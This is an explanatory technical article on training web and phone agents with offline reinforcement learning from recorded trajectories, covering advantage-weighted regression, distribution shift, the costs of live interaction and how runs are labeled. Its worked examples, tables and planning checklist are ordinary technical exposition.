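# Offline reinforcement learning for web and phone agents from recorded trajectories, and the limits of advantage-weighted fine-tuning

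## Browser and phone agents, their recorded runs, and the terms of reinforcement learning

A browser or phone agent is a program that carries out a written instruction by operating the same pages and screens a person would use. It runs on a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Software gives the model the instruction and the current screen, the model outputs one action, and the software performs it. This repeats until the agent signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps. Developers can train an agent by letting it practise on live sites and devices, or from recordings of earlier attempts. Offline reinforcement learning uses only the recordings and their outcomes, and aims to produce an agent that does better than whoever made the recordings. Advantage-weighted regression is a simple offline method that trains the model to copy the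 recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents completed web tasks through raw keyboard and mouse actions, and trained the agents on human demonstrations and by trial and error. The tasks in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) were mostly synthetic, such as ticking the right checkboxes or forwarding an email in a window of 160 by 210 pixels. Even on these tasks, an agent that clicked more or less at random hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the networks of that period were shallow and tended to overfit to particular page layouts. From about 2023, developers instead started with large pretrained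 models that could already read a page and follow an instruction, and fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI staff trace the company's ChatGPT agent back to the 2017 work and explain that a model must manage basic tasks before reinforcement learning can start. Agents have improved quickly. The best agent tested in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) finished 14% of the web tasks. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 83.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), and the top agents in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) scored 98% from screenshots alone. Smaller models are still usually trained on recorded runs. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters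 on about 3,100 of them.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

The test environment of Zhou and colleagues consists of self-hosted versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. The agent gets the page's address, the open tabs, and the content of the front tab as raw HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Raw HTML is the page's source code, arranged as a tree. The accessibility tree is a trimmed version of that tree for assistive software such as screen readers, and each entry gives an element's role (link, button, heading), its text and a few properties. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the entry for one button on a shop's administration page is `[14]: button 'Reload Data'`.

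Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) train the agents in *MolmoWeb* on screenshots alone, partly because the accessibility tree for a single page can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. They add that page code varies from site to site and can be misleading where scripts draw the content. However, an agent that works from screenshots must read small print and point accurately. On phones there is often little choice but to use screenshots. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Android in the Wild* that Android opens its element tree only to apps registered as accessibility tools, and that the tree misses embedded web pages.

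Agents choose from a short list of actions. In a browser, they can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. They identify a target by screen coordinates or by the number that the environment puts in front of each element, so `click [1582]` presses the button listed as `[1582] Add to Cart`. An agent using numbers only has to pick an item from a list, whereas a click by coordinates can miss if it is a few pixels off. On phones, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) allows taps and slides at given positions, typing, and the Home, Back and Enter buttons.

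Many action sets also include a way to end the run. In *VisualWebArena* (2024) it is `stop [answer]`, which ends the attempt and returns an answer if the task asked for one. The agent has to learn this action like any other. Liu and colleagues saw agents press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the boxes differed between demonstrations.

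### What one recorded run contains

A recorded run, or trajectory, is the log of one attempt at a task. It contains the instruction, alternating screens and actions ending with the last screen, and the outcome. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also keep the website's log of the requests it received, so a checker can test what the agent actually did. The collection pipeline in *MemoWM* (2026) saves the goal, page address, accessibility tree, screenshot, action and success outcome with every step.

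On phones the record is leaner. Rawles and colleagues collected 715,142 runs with an average of 6.5 steps. Each step pairs a screenshot with up to four fields: the type of action, the point where the finger touched the screen, the point where it lifted, and any typed text. (A tap is a gesture whose two points nearly coincide.)

Recorded outcomes should be trusted less than the rest of the record. The people who made the Android runs ended each one by pressing a button for "complete" or "impossible", so the outcome is their own report, with no separate check. Gupta and colleagues had a language model judge the runs that their automated agents produced, and kept only those it passed. That filtering is sensible for training by plain imitation, but a method that compares good actions with bad ones also needs the bad ones.

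### State, action, policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation in which the agent must act, and the *action* is what it does there. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in a state. For these agents, the policy is the model. The *behavior policy* is the person or program that chose the recorded actions, such as a crowdworker, a script or an earlier model. In a large collection, it is usually a mixture of such sources.

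The agent never observes the full state, because the screen doesn't show things like stock levels, hidden settings and unfinished network requests. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as partially observed and let the policy depend on the history of screens and actions. In practice, each team summarizes this history. Bai and colleagues use the last two screenshots, while Gupta and colleagues use the current screenshot, the page's URL and title, and the actions from the previous ten steps.

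The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. It is usually 1 at the end of a run that completed the task and 0 otherwise, including at every intermediate step. An evaluator, either a program that inspects the site's data or a model that examines the screens, determines whether the task was completed. If a run of twenty steps fails, the reward doesn't show which steps were wrong.

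Value functions spread that one verdict over the steps. V(s) is the reward that a given policy can expect from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a in that state and then carries on as usual. With rewards of 1 and 0, both are simply chances of success. The *advantage* is the difference,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better the action is than what the policy does in that state on average. Many formulas also include a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. A discount favors short routes, and with it V is no longer exactly a probability.

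### Ten runs and a cheap mouse

Suppose an agent's task is to open the cheapest wireless mouse in an online shop, and ten recorded runs have reached the same results page. In seven runs, the agent clicks the first result. It stops there in six of them, and in the other it finds a cheaper mouse under "similar products", opens it and succeeds. In the remaining three runs, the agent sorts the results by price, then opens the right mouse in two and a wired model by mistake in the third.

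| Action on the results page | Runs | Successes | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first result | 7 | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Sort by price | 3 | 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | +0.37 |
| All ten runs | 10 | 3 | V = 3/10 = 0.30 | |

The two advantages, weighted by how often each action occurs, always add up to zero because V is the average of the Qs. An advantage therefore only compares recorded actions with each other. If all ten runs had clicked the first result, that click would have an advantage of exactly 0, and we could not calculate from the records that sorting is better. Discarding the failed runs also makes every advantage 0, because V and every Q become 1 (ignoring any discount), so the weighting treats all the remaining actions equally.

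The figures also depend on the people or programs that made the records. The 0.67 for sorting is the chance of success for an agent that sorts and then continues as in these runs, which includes sometimes choosing a wired mouse. It is based on three runs. If one of the two successful ones had failed, Q for sorting would drop to 0.33, V to 0.20, and the advantage from +0.37 to +0.13.

Real records seldom allow such a tally, because prices, advertisements and the order of results change between visits, and two runs hardly ever meet exactly the same screen. A neural network has to estimate V from screens that look similar, and its errors carry over into the advantages. The advantages also depend on the reward scale. Liu and colleagues gave +1 for success and −1 for failure, and on that scale both advantages in the table double.

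### Copying, filtering and live practice

Behavior cloning is supervised training that ignores rewards. The model learns to reproduce each recorded action from the screen, instruction and history that preceded it. A perfect clone of the ten mouse runs would click the first result 70% of the time, sort 30% of the time, and succeed in 30% of attempts, the same rate as the original runs.

Filtered behavior cloning drops the failed runs before training. One click and two sorts remain, so the new clone sorts two times in three. Even if nothing improves after the results page, its success rate is 1/3 × 0.14 + 2/3 × 0.67, or about 0.49. That is a large gain over plain cloning's 0.30, achieved without estimating any advantages. Always sorting would give 0.67, so on this page advantage weighting can add only the improvement from 0.49 to 0.67. Comparing it only with plain cloning would also credit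 it with the gain from 0.30 to 0.49, which filtering alone provides.

Filtering cannot judge single steps. It keeps the poor first click of the run that recovered later, and it discards the correct sorting step of the run that ended at a wired mouse. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, found the same problem in their desktop recordings, where successful runs contained wrong actions and failed runs contained correct ones. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difficulty as telling good behavior from lucky behavior, and see value functions as the way to do this because they average over many outcomes.

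Reinforcement learning methods also differ in where their runs come from. In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a live environment during training and learns from the runs it produces. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a set of runs fixed before training. Offline-to-online training starts with a fixed set and then continues in a live environment. Bai and colleagues did this with phone agents, and Hu and colleagues classify such methods as "hybrid". "Off-policy" means only that a learner reuses runs from older policies; the learner may also be collecting new ones.

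The update rule alone is not enough to tell which of these regimes a team used. Filtered behavior cloning is offline if it trains on a fixed archive, but the same loss function is used online if the current model produces new runs every round and the trainer clones the successful ones. Some papers call the online version RFT, while Hu and colleagues use RFT to mean "reinforcement fine-tuning", which covers any use of reinforcement learning to fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model. To know what produced a reported gain, a reader has to look up how the team collected its runs.

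### Distribution shift

An agent that learns from recorded runs learns what to do on the screens in those runs. Once it acts by itself, it makes small errors, which lead to screens the recorded runs may never have visited. Suppose the mouse-buying agent accidentally clicks an advertisement and lands on a different shop's page. None of the ten runs went there, so the agent has no example to follow and its next action is closer to a guess. Each bad guess takes the run further from the recorded data. This mismatch between the situations in training and those the agent meets in use is called *distribution shift*.

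Mistakes that an agent cannot recover from do more harm in longer tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred and always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.2 steps off course in a 20-step task and 0.4 in a 40-step task. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the averages are about 2 and 7 steps. Hu and colleagues give the general result that the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the worst-case cost can grow with the square of the length.

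The typical symptom is an agent stuck in a loop. In 2018 Liu and colleagues watched agents pretrained on demonstrations tick and untick the same checkbox. In 2026 Gupta and colleagues, with a far larger model and 278,500 training trajectories, still saw theirs click repeatedly on one spot or keep scrolling after scrolling had failed. This happened when the model always chose its most likely output. Choosing outputs with some randomness broke the loops and raised success on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, from 61.4% to 68.5%.

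Bu and colleagues measured how well agents recover from mistakes. They took failed desktop runs, had experts identify the action that caused each failure, replayed the run through that action and up to five steps beyond it, then let an agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the stronger models tested, completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over directly after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. For OpenCUA-7B, a smaller open model, the rate fell from 40.7% to 19.0%. Not all of this drop is due to distribution shift, since a screen five steps off course is also further from the goal and the history given to the agent is misleading. But they also compared the agents' errors with those in three common training sets, and found that the training data concentrate on errors that are visible immediately, such as a click that does nothing, while many of the agents' errors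 become apparent only several steps later.

Distribution shift also affects value estimates. No run in the mouse example used the shop's "wireless only" filter, so the records contain no evidence about its Q, but a neural network will still produce a number for it. A training method that searches for the action with the highest Q tends to find actions whose values the network has overestimated, and without live runs nothing corrects the error. Advantage-weighted regression avoids this search because it puts weights only on recorded actions.

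Finally, recordings go out of date as shops redesign their pages and apps update, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Bai and colleagues trained a phone agent on runs from the first three days of June 2024, froze it, and tested it on shopping tasks from 7 to 11 June. Its success rate was already declining.

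## What live interaction costs and when recorded runs are the better start

Live training largely avoids the distribution shift and outdated pages that come with recorded runs. But every live attempt takes time on a running browser or phone emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a server), needs an evaluator to judge it, and may change something that can't be undone. These demands and risks vary widely between sites and tasks, and they often decide whether a team should start with recordings.

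### Inside one live step

In a live step, the software waits for the model's action, performs it, lets the page or app redraw, and captures the new screen. Hu and colleagues put everything except the model's work at 0.5 to 2 seconds, and give these ranges for its parts:

| | Self-hosted website | Desktop virtual machine | Phone emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering and capture | 0.3–1.0 s | 0.5–2.0 s | 0.5–2.0 s |
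| Network and server | 0.1–0.8 s | varies | 0 to over 1 s |
| Reading the page's structure | 0.1–0.5 s | 0.1–1.0 s | 0.1–0.5 s |
| Steps per second, one copy | 0.5–2 | 0.2–1.5 | 0.3–2 |
| Steps per second, many copies | 15–150 (32–128 copies) | 5–60 (16–64 copies) | 20–300 (32–256 copies) |

They offer these as order-of-magnitude values for planning. The parts overlap in time, so they don't simply add up.

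Live interaction also takes GPU time to run the model. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) report a speed test that gives an estimate in *WebGym*, a collection of nearly 300,000 web tasks with software that runs many browsers at once. The software finished 1,800 runs, averaging 13.2 steps, in 30 minutes on 128 CPUs, with the model running on 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is 43,200 GPU-seconds for 23,760 steps, so a step took at most about 1.8 seconds of one GPU's time. Longer answers take more computation. Before training, the version of their eight-billion-parameter model that reasons at length wrote 2,139 characters per step, compared with 1,088 for the plain version.

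Each browser was much slower than you would expect from these numbers. With 256 browsers open, each finished a step about every 19 seconds if all of them stayed busy. Much of that time was probably spent queueing, since requests pile up once the GPUs are saturated. Timing complete steps on a loaded system is therefore a better way to plan a training run than adding up figures for the parts.

Evaluation and reset usually happen once per run, and Hu and colleagues' ranges include neither. A program that checks the result needs little compute. For the phone tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, it checks the emulated phone's own database. Using a model as the judge takes more compute. In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) train phone agents in emulators and send the last few screenshots of each run to a judge with 72 billion parameters. WebGym's evaluator first picks out the informative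 screenshots and then judges each criterion of the task, so a task with nine criteria needs nine verdicts.

A reset can be as simple as returning a phone to its home screen, where every DigiRL run begins. Office tasks on a full computer need more setup. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) creates a virtual machine for each run, uploads the task's files, sets up the applications, and removes the machine afterwards. Resetting a self-hosted shop also requires restoring the database that holds its orders and accounts.

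### Running many environments at once

Bai and colleagues collected 0.74 runs per minute for DigiRL, their phone agent, with all emulators on one server with 64 CPUs, and 1.74 per minute with the same number of CPUs spread over several servers. At those speeds, a thousand runs, about as many as DigiRL's live phase used, would take 22.5 hours on the single server and 9.6 hours on several. Speed grew almost in proportion to the hardware up to 64 emulators on 128 CPUs, but collecting runs remained the bottleneck in training.

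Adding machines helps less if they sit idle. In the simplest design, the software waits for the slowest page to load, sends every screenshot to the GPUs together, and waits for all the answers before any browser continues. This leaves the GPUs idle while pages load and the CPUs idle while the model writes. In WebGym's design, each browser sends its screenshot as soon as it has one, and a new task starts whenever a run ends.

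On 64 CPUs and 24 GPUs, the lockstep design took 264 minutes (about 106 GPU-hours) to collect 1,800 runs, and WebGym's design took 48.6 minutes (about 19 GPU-hours). With 128 CPUs, WebGym's time fell to 30 minutes (12 GPU-hours). Adding more CPUs beyond that helped little because the GPUs had become the limit.

| System | Hardware | Runs per minute | Time for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, emulators on one server | 64 CPUs | 0.74 | 22.5 hours |
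| DigiRL, emulators on several servers | 64 CPUs | 1.74 | 9.6 hours |
| WebGym, browsers in lockstep | 64 CPUs, 24 H100s | 6.8 | 2.4 hours |
| WebGym, independent browsers | 64 CPUs, 24 H100s | 37 | 27 minutes |
| WebGym, independent browsers | 128 CPUs, 24 H100s | 60 | 17 minutes |

The DigiRL and WebGym rows are not directly comparable. DigiRL's machines had one Tesla T4, a much weaker GPU, for every 16 CPUs, and emulating a phone takes more resources than running a browser. WebGym can run up to two browsers per CPU, whereas Shi and colleagues give each emulated phone two CPU cores and 3 GB of memory. They train in batches of 128 runs, so one emulator per run would take 256 cores and 384 GB.

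MobileGUI-RL also collects its runs asynchronously, with emulators on CPU machines and the model on GPU servers, but Shi and colleagues report no collection speed. Their smaller agent made eight attempts at each of 436 tasks, or 3,488 runs, which would take about 33 hours at DigiRL's 1.74 runs per minute. For websites, *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) opens several browsers per task, each with its own cookies and the same starting page, so the agent can work in them in parallel. Hu and colleagues list MAI-UI as another phone system that separates emulators from the model. For planning, they give a range of 20 to 300 steps per second for up to 256 emulators, excluding the model's time. With that time included, WebGym's 256 browsers ran about 13 steps per second.

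Asynchronous collection also complicates learning, because the trainer may update the model before a run ends and then train it on an older version's actions. The Tencent team compares the probabilities that the old and current models give each token of a recorded answer, and ignores tokens where they differ too much.

### How many steps training takes

The number of steps matters as well as their speed, and some methods need many more steps than others. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (Feng, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many model calls several methods made while gathering training data. On WebArena, plain sampling, in which the agent attempts each task several times and the trainer keeps the successful runs, took 23,250 calls with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 24,618 with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. On WebShop, a simulated shop, plain sampling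 took 168,621 calls with the Qwen model, while GRPO took about 242,000. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is an online method that also has the agent attempt each task several times, then makes the actions of the better runs in each group more likely and those of the worse runs less likely.

The tenfold gap between 23,000 and 242,000 calls mostly reflects the number of training tasks, which was 551 on WebArena and 6,410 on WebShop. Per task, plain sampling on WebArena used about 42 calls and GRPO on WebShop about 38. The two methods can be compared fairly within WebShop, where GRPO used 44% more calls than plain sampling. The Qwen model completed 80.8% of the test tasks with GRPO and 60.0% with plain sampling.

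Each call corresponds to roughly one step. At 0.5 to 2 seconds per step, a single browser would need 3 to 13 hours for the 23,250 WebArena calls, excluding the model's time. WebGym's system, at 13 steps per second, would need half an hour. For 242,000 calls, the single browser would need 34 to 134 hours and WebGym's system about five. WebShop is a lightweight simulation and would run faster than this, but a real shop would not run faster.

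Some training runs are far larger. When Bai, Taymanov and colleagues repeated their WebGym training, the two runs' success rates differed widely at first and became similar only after about 24,000 trajectories. Collecting that many takes 6.7 hours at the fastest WebGym speed in the table, and 59 hours with browsers running in lockstep on 64 CPUs.

Rare success also pushes the count up. Feng and colleagues model a task as a series of critical decisions, all of which the agent must get right. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts when there are ten decisions, 12% when there are twenty, and 4% when there are thirty, so it needs on average about 3, 8 and 24 attempts for one success. The model is crude because agents recover from some mistakes, but it explains why learning long tasks by trial and error takes so many attempts. Failed runs also tend to be longer.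 In one test of DigiRL on shopping tasks, successful runs averaged 7.2 steps, while all runs averaged 11.4.

Methods that compare attempts within a group have nothing to compare when all the attempts fail or all succeed, so the Tencent team discards those groups. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts per task. If it succeeds on one attempt in twenty, about two-thirds of groups contain only failures. If it succeeds on one in five, about one-sixth do. Raising the starting success rate with recorded runs can therefore save a lot of live interaction time, even when the recordings alone cannot make the agent good enough.

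### Costs other than time

Many sites try to keep automated visitors out. Bai and colleagues removed Amazon and all add-to-cart tasks from DigiRL's shopping tasks because both often triggered captchas, the puzzles that sites use to detect bots. That left five shops and three operations: opening the site, searching it, and selecting a result. Some sites still blocked the agent temporarily for visiting too often. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues keep a list of websites that refuse access and update it during training so that the agent stops trying them.

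Logins cause similar trouble. Bai and colleagues dropped two groups of phone tasks, installing apps and using Google's apps, because these need an active Google account, and using one account on many emulators at once can trigger security alarms. The remaining tasks are not a fair sample of what users want. Recordings of people at work can fill some of the gaps, because people can pass captchas and are already logged in.

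Live interaction also risks actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a message, paying for an order or deleting a file. An agent that learns by trial and error will make such mistakes, possibly hundreds of times. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, permission checks before risky actions, ways to roll back changes, and a human who can step in. A wrong order does no harm on a private copy of a shop. On the real shop, a permission check that blocks the order also keeps the agent from learning how to finish the purchase.

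Even harmless actions can spoil later runs. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that has to log out of an account and then edit the account's profile, which it can no longer reach. They use the example to argue for training on runs from the current agent, since old recordings made while logged in would teach it to expect access. Restoring the login between tasks would also solve the problem, if a team can do it. Giving each browser its own cookies keeps logins separate, but if the browsers share one copy of the site, a comment the agent deletes in one disappears from all of them.

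Finally, live training needs tasks with a known starting state and a reliable check, which take work to build. For each task, the Tencent team requires a check program that rejects the starting state and accepts a reference solution. They then test the program on a wrong result that looks right and on a correct result reached another way. Shi and colleagues generated 1,251 phone tasks automatically and kept 436 after a language model simulated each attempt in text to see whether the task was feasible.

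### Recorded runs first, live runs second

Current systems usually combine recorded runs with live interaction. UI-Mate, released in August 2026, starts with supervised training on filtered recorded runs and continues with online reinforcement learning on tasks with programs that check the result. A judge model removes runs whose task was impossible, ambiguous or already complete at the start, and keeps a run only if the screens and actions support every result the instruction asked for. The team adds recordings made by people because its automated runs favor tasks that current agents can already do.

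Wei and colleagues also begin with behavior cloning and then train online. They report starting with 9,460 trajectories, but this is probably a count of steps, because Feng and colleagues list a WebArena set with 9,460 steps in 1,122 runs. About a thousand is therefore the better guide to how many recordings a first stage needs.

DigiRL followed the same order, but its first stage used offline reinforcement learning instead of plain imitation, with about 500 recorded runs before 1,000 live ones. An advantage-weighted method is worth using in that stage only if it beats filtered behavior cloning, which is simpler and already standard.

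The time that recordings save depends on where they come from. Bai and colleagues also trained a purely offline version of DigiRL on about 1,500 runs, which they collected by running their starting agent in the emulators. At 1.74 runs per minute, this took about 14 hours, roughly as much emulator time as 1,500 live training runs would have taken. The live version did better with the same number of runs, scoring 71.9% against 62.8% on general tasks. Recordings that already exist, from customer support, software testing or an earlier agent, need no new emulator time.

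Recordings save more time when a team reuses them. A team that wants to compare five settings of a training method can train all five on the same recordings, while five live training runs of 1,000 attempts each would take 48 hours at DigiRL's speed. The team still has to test the five agents live, because recordings cannot show directly how often a new agent succeeds. At the same speed, DigiRL's 96 test tasks take about 55 minutes per agent.

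Reuse has a time limit, though. DigiRL's recordings were already out of date when Bai and colleagues began their offline-to-online experiments.

### Choosing where to start

Four checks, in this order, settle most cases.

1. **Resettability.** Find out whether the environment can return to the same starting state before every run. A self-hosted site, an emulator or a virtual machine usually can. A live third-party site cannot, although tasks that only look something up leave little behind to reset. If the task changes things and the environment has no reset, train on recordings.

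2. **Risk.** Write down the worst thing a wrong action could do. If the answer involves money, messages to real people or lost data, keep the untrained agent away from the real system. Train it on recordings, or on a copy if one exists, and require a person's approval for risky actions when testing it for real.

3. **Step time.** Measure a complete step under load, including the model and any queueing, and estimate the collection time:

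   hours = runs × steps per run × seconds per step ÷ (3,600 × parallel environments)

With 32 browsers, 3,000 runs of 13 steps at 20 seconds per step take about 6.8 hours. Resets and the evaluator add to that time, and the total is then multiplied by the number of times the team expects to repeat the training. If the result is a few days or less, live training is realistic. If it is several weeks, it is better to settle as many choices as possible with recordings and save live runs for the end.

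4. **Existing records.** Check how many runs there are, whether they show the current version of the site, and whether anyone has verified their outcomes. About a thousand successful runs are enough to try filtered behavior cloning. Offline reinforcement learning needs failures as well, with outcomes that can be trusted. If there are no records but the starting agent succeeds now and then, go straight to live runs and save all of them. If it almost never succeeds, pay people or a stronger agent to record demonstrations first.

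A company with a test copy of its own order system and a year of support recordings would first train its agent to imitate the successful runs, then move to live training on the copy. A team whose agent has to work on other companies' banking sites would train on recordings and use the real sites only for supervised tests.

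## Collecting, labeling and selecting the recorded runs

Recorded runs can come from support recordings, paid demonstrations or the logs of an earlier agent. These sources differ in how many attempts failed, how reliably the failures are labeled, and how old the pages are. Missing or mislabeled failures matter most for advantage weighting, because it needs failed runs for comparison.

### Demonstrations by people and runs by an earlier agent

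For Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues paid raters to carry out instructions on emulated phones, using a mouse and keyboard. They asked the raters to avoid irrelevant taps and needless scrolling, and began each run on a random screen so that the raters had to navigate to the right app. The runs are spread very unevenly across instructions. Of the 715,142 runs, 625,542 repeat 306 instructions for Google's own apps, about 2,000 runs per instruction, while the 28,061 shopping runs cover 13,473 instructions, about two runs per instruction. Mind2Web has 2,350 human demonstrations on 137 real websites, averaging 7.3 steps.

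Both collections suit imitation, but neither is a good source of failed attempts. Raters pressed "impossible" when nobody could carry out the instruction, such as turning on the flashlight of an emulated phone. So even 2,000 runs of one instruction are of little use for learning which actions lead to failure.

In *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* (2023), Furuta, Lee and colleagues trained their web agent, WebGUM, on "demonstrations" produced by earlier agents. The tasks come from MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated web pages. An existing fine-tuned model first attempted each task 100 times, which gave 2,800 successful runs. The team fine-tuned a stronger model on those runs and had it attempt each task 10,000 times, which gave 347,000 more. They probably kept only successes again, since 10,000 attempts at each of the 56 tasks in their test would make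 560,000 runs. For tasks that the fine-tuned model handled badly, they added 54,000 runs from an agent that prompts a commercial language model.

Trained on all these runs, a WebGUM with three billion parameters completed 94.2% of the tasks. An earlier agent trained on 2.4 million human demonstrations and billions of frames of live practice had reached 93.5%, but only 32.0% without the live practice. Much of WebGUM's lead came from its starting model, which already followed instructions well. A small version that read only HTML and trained on the first 2,800 runs completed 55.7% of the tasks, while the previous best supervised model completed 49.8% after training on 347,000. Comparing two datasets therefore means little unless the agents trained on them start from the same model.

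DigiRL's offline runs also came from an earlier agent, but Bai and colleagues kept the failures. That agent's success rate on the general training tasks was only 12.5%. The 1,552 offline runs cover those 545 tasks, with just under three attempts per task on average. If all the tasks were equally hard, about two-thirds would have no successful run. A value network can generalize from similar tasks, but it helps to make more attempts at fewer tasks, so that successful and failed runs pass through the same screens.

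Most teams will want both human and agent runs, because people can record harder tasks and an agent's own runs contain the mistakes it is likely to repeat. But if nearly all the human runs succeed and nearly all the agent's runs fail, a value network can learn to predict success from any visible sign of the source, such as window size. Recording both on the same devices and including some successful agent runs reduces this risk.

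### Why successes alone leave nothing to weight

Advantage-weighted regression multiplies the cloning loss of each recorded step by

weight = exp((R − V(s)) / β),

where R, the total reward from that step to the end of the run, stands in for Q, and β is the temperature, which sets how strongly the method prefers better actions. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, work out what happens when the rewards carry no information. If every reward is 0, every R is 0 and V is 0 everywhere, so each weight is exp(0) = 1. What remains is the ordinary cloning loss. A set of successes gives the same result, as in the mouse example, where discarding the failed runs made every advantage 0.

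A constant reward on every step is slightly different, because R then depends on how many steps are left. The advantages are still 0 if all runs through a screen take equally long from there, but otherwise the weights depend on length. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and two runs leave the same page, one finishing after three more steps and the other after five. V is −4, the advantages are +1 and −1, and at β = 1 the weights are about 2.72 and 0.37. With +1 per step, the longer run would get the larger weight. Run length can thus provide a signal even when nobody has labeled the outcomes, but it can mislead a web or phone agent, since a run that gives up early is also short.

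A discount factor also makes the weights in a set of successful runs depend on run length. At 0.95 per step, a reward three steps away counts as 0.86 and one ten steps away as 0.60, so at β = 1 the shorter run gets about 1.3 times the weight of the longer one. The data still contain no evidence about what makes an attempt fail.

Shin and colleagues also tested how much rewards matter on D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement learning problems, many with simulated robots. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, or with the average reward, and trained again. Rewards mattered when the recordings were not already good examples of the task. With BCQ, an offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, a simulated running robot scored 11,030 with zeros and 10,906 with the true rewards when the data contained many expert runs. In a maze where the recorded trips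 went to random goals, replacing the rewards lowered the score from 104 to 42.

The same check works for browser and phone agents. Researchers can give every run the same outcome, retrain the agent, and compare its success rate with the original agent's. If the rate barely drops, the outcomes contributed little to the gain. The comparison with filtered cloning is still necessary.

The policy doesn't have to copy failed runs. In DigiRL's offline phase, the value networks learn from all the runs, and the policy learns only from the successful ones. The advantages still separate good steps from bad because V was also trained on the failures. In the cheap mouse example, the lucky click on the first result keeps its negative advantage even though that run succeeded.

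### What to store with each step

Records outlast the model they were made for, so it pays to store more than the first training run needs.

| Field | What to store | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The screenshot and, where the platform offers it, the HTML or accessibility tree | Training agents that read either kind of input |
| Action target | The coordinates, the element under them, and any typed text | Converting between clicks by position and clicks by element number |
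| History | Run number, step number, and all earlier screens and actions | Rebuilding whatever summary of the past a new model expects |
| Outcome | The label, the person or evaluator behind it, and the final screen | Relabeling old runs with a better evaluator |
| Date | The time of the run and the version of the app or site | Finding runs that predate a redesign |
| Model version | The person or model that acted, its settings, and its written reasoning in a separate field | Separating strong sources from weak ones |

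Several published datasets lack one of these fields. The older human demonstrations for MiniWoB++ contain page structure but no images, which is one reason Furuta and colleagues collected new runs. In Android in the Wild, a third of the runs in the standard test include taps that match no detected element, so an agent that picks elements from a numbered list cannot reproduce them. The same dataset stores the Android version and the device type but no date. It does keep the order of the steps, so Rawles and colleagues could give their cloned agent the two previous steps as well as the current screen. With those steps, the share of its actions that matched the raters' rose from 68.7% to 73.1%.

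The reasoning needs its own field because a new model may learn poorly from reasoning written in another model's style. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 10,000 randomly chosen steps from AgentTrek, a set of web runs generated from online tutorials. It completed 16.5% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, about the same as the 16.4% it completed before training. When the model rewrote the reasoning in its own style before fine-tuning, leaving the actions unchanged, it completed 18.2%.

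### Three ways to label a run

Hand-written checks, like those that AndroidWorld runs on the phone's database, are precise, but each kind of task needs its own. They also need the final state of the app or site, so they can rarely be used to label old recordings that contain only screenshots.

A prompted model can label recorded runs by judging their screenshots. Bai and colleagues used Google's general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro and included a few runs with human verdicts in the prompt as examples.

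The third option is a reward model trained on human judgments. Shin and colleagues show a person two short stretches of recorded behavior and ask which is better. They fit a network whose total reward over each stretch predicts the choice, then use it to label every recorded step. To save the person's time, they train several networks and ask about the pairs on which the networks disagree most. After five rounds of such questions in one simulated maze, advantage-weighted regression scored 93.5, compared with 78.2 when the pairs were chosen at random, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true rewards give 100. Mazes and simulated robots are simpler than online shops and phone apps, where a person may have to read several screens to compare two runs.

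Prompted models are the most practical choice for judging existing recordings, and *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they are wrong. The test contains 1,409 runs from desktop, phone and web tasks, 700 of them successful. Each judging method was tested with the same eight models, and the table gives the averages. Precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

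| Judging method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, last 2 screenshots | 79.1% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| ZeroGUI, last 10 screenshots | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| OS-Themis, verification in several steps | 82.7% | 88.0% | 75.5% |
| AdaptRubric | 86.7% | 86.8% | 86.5% |

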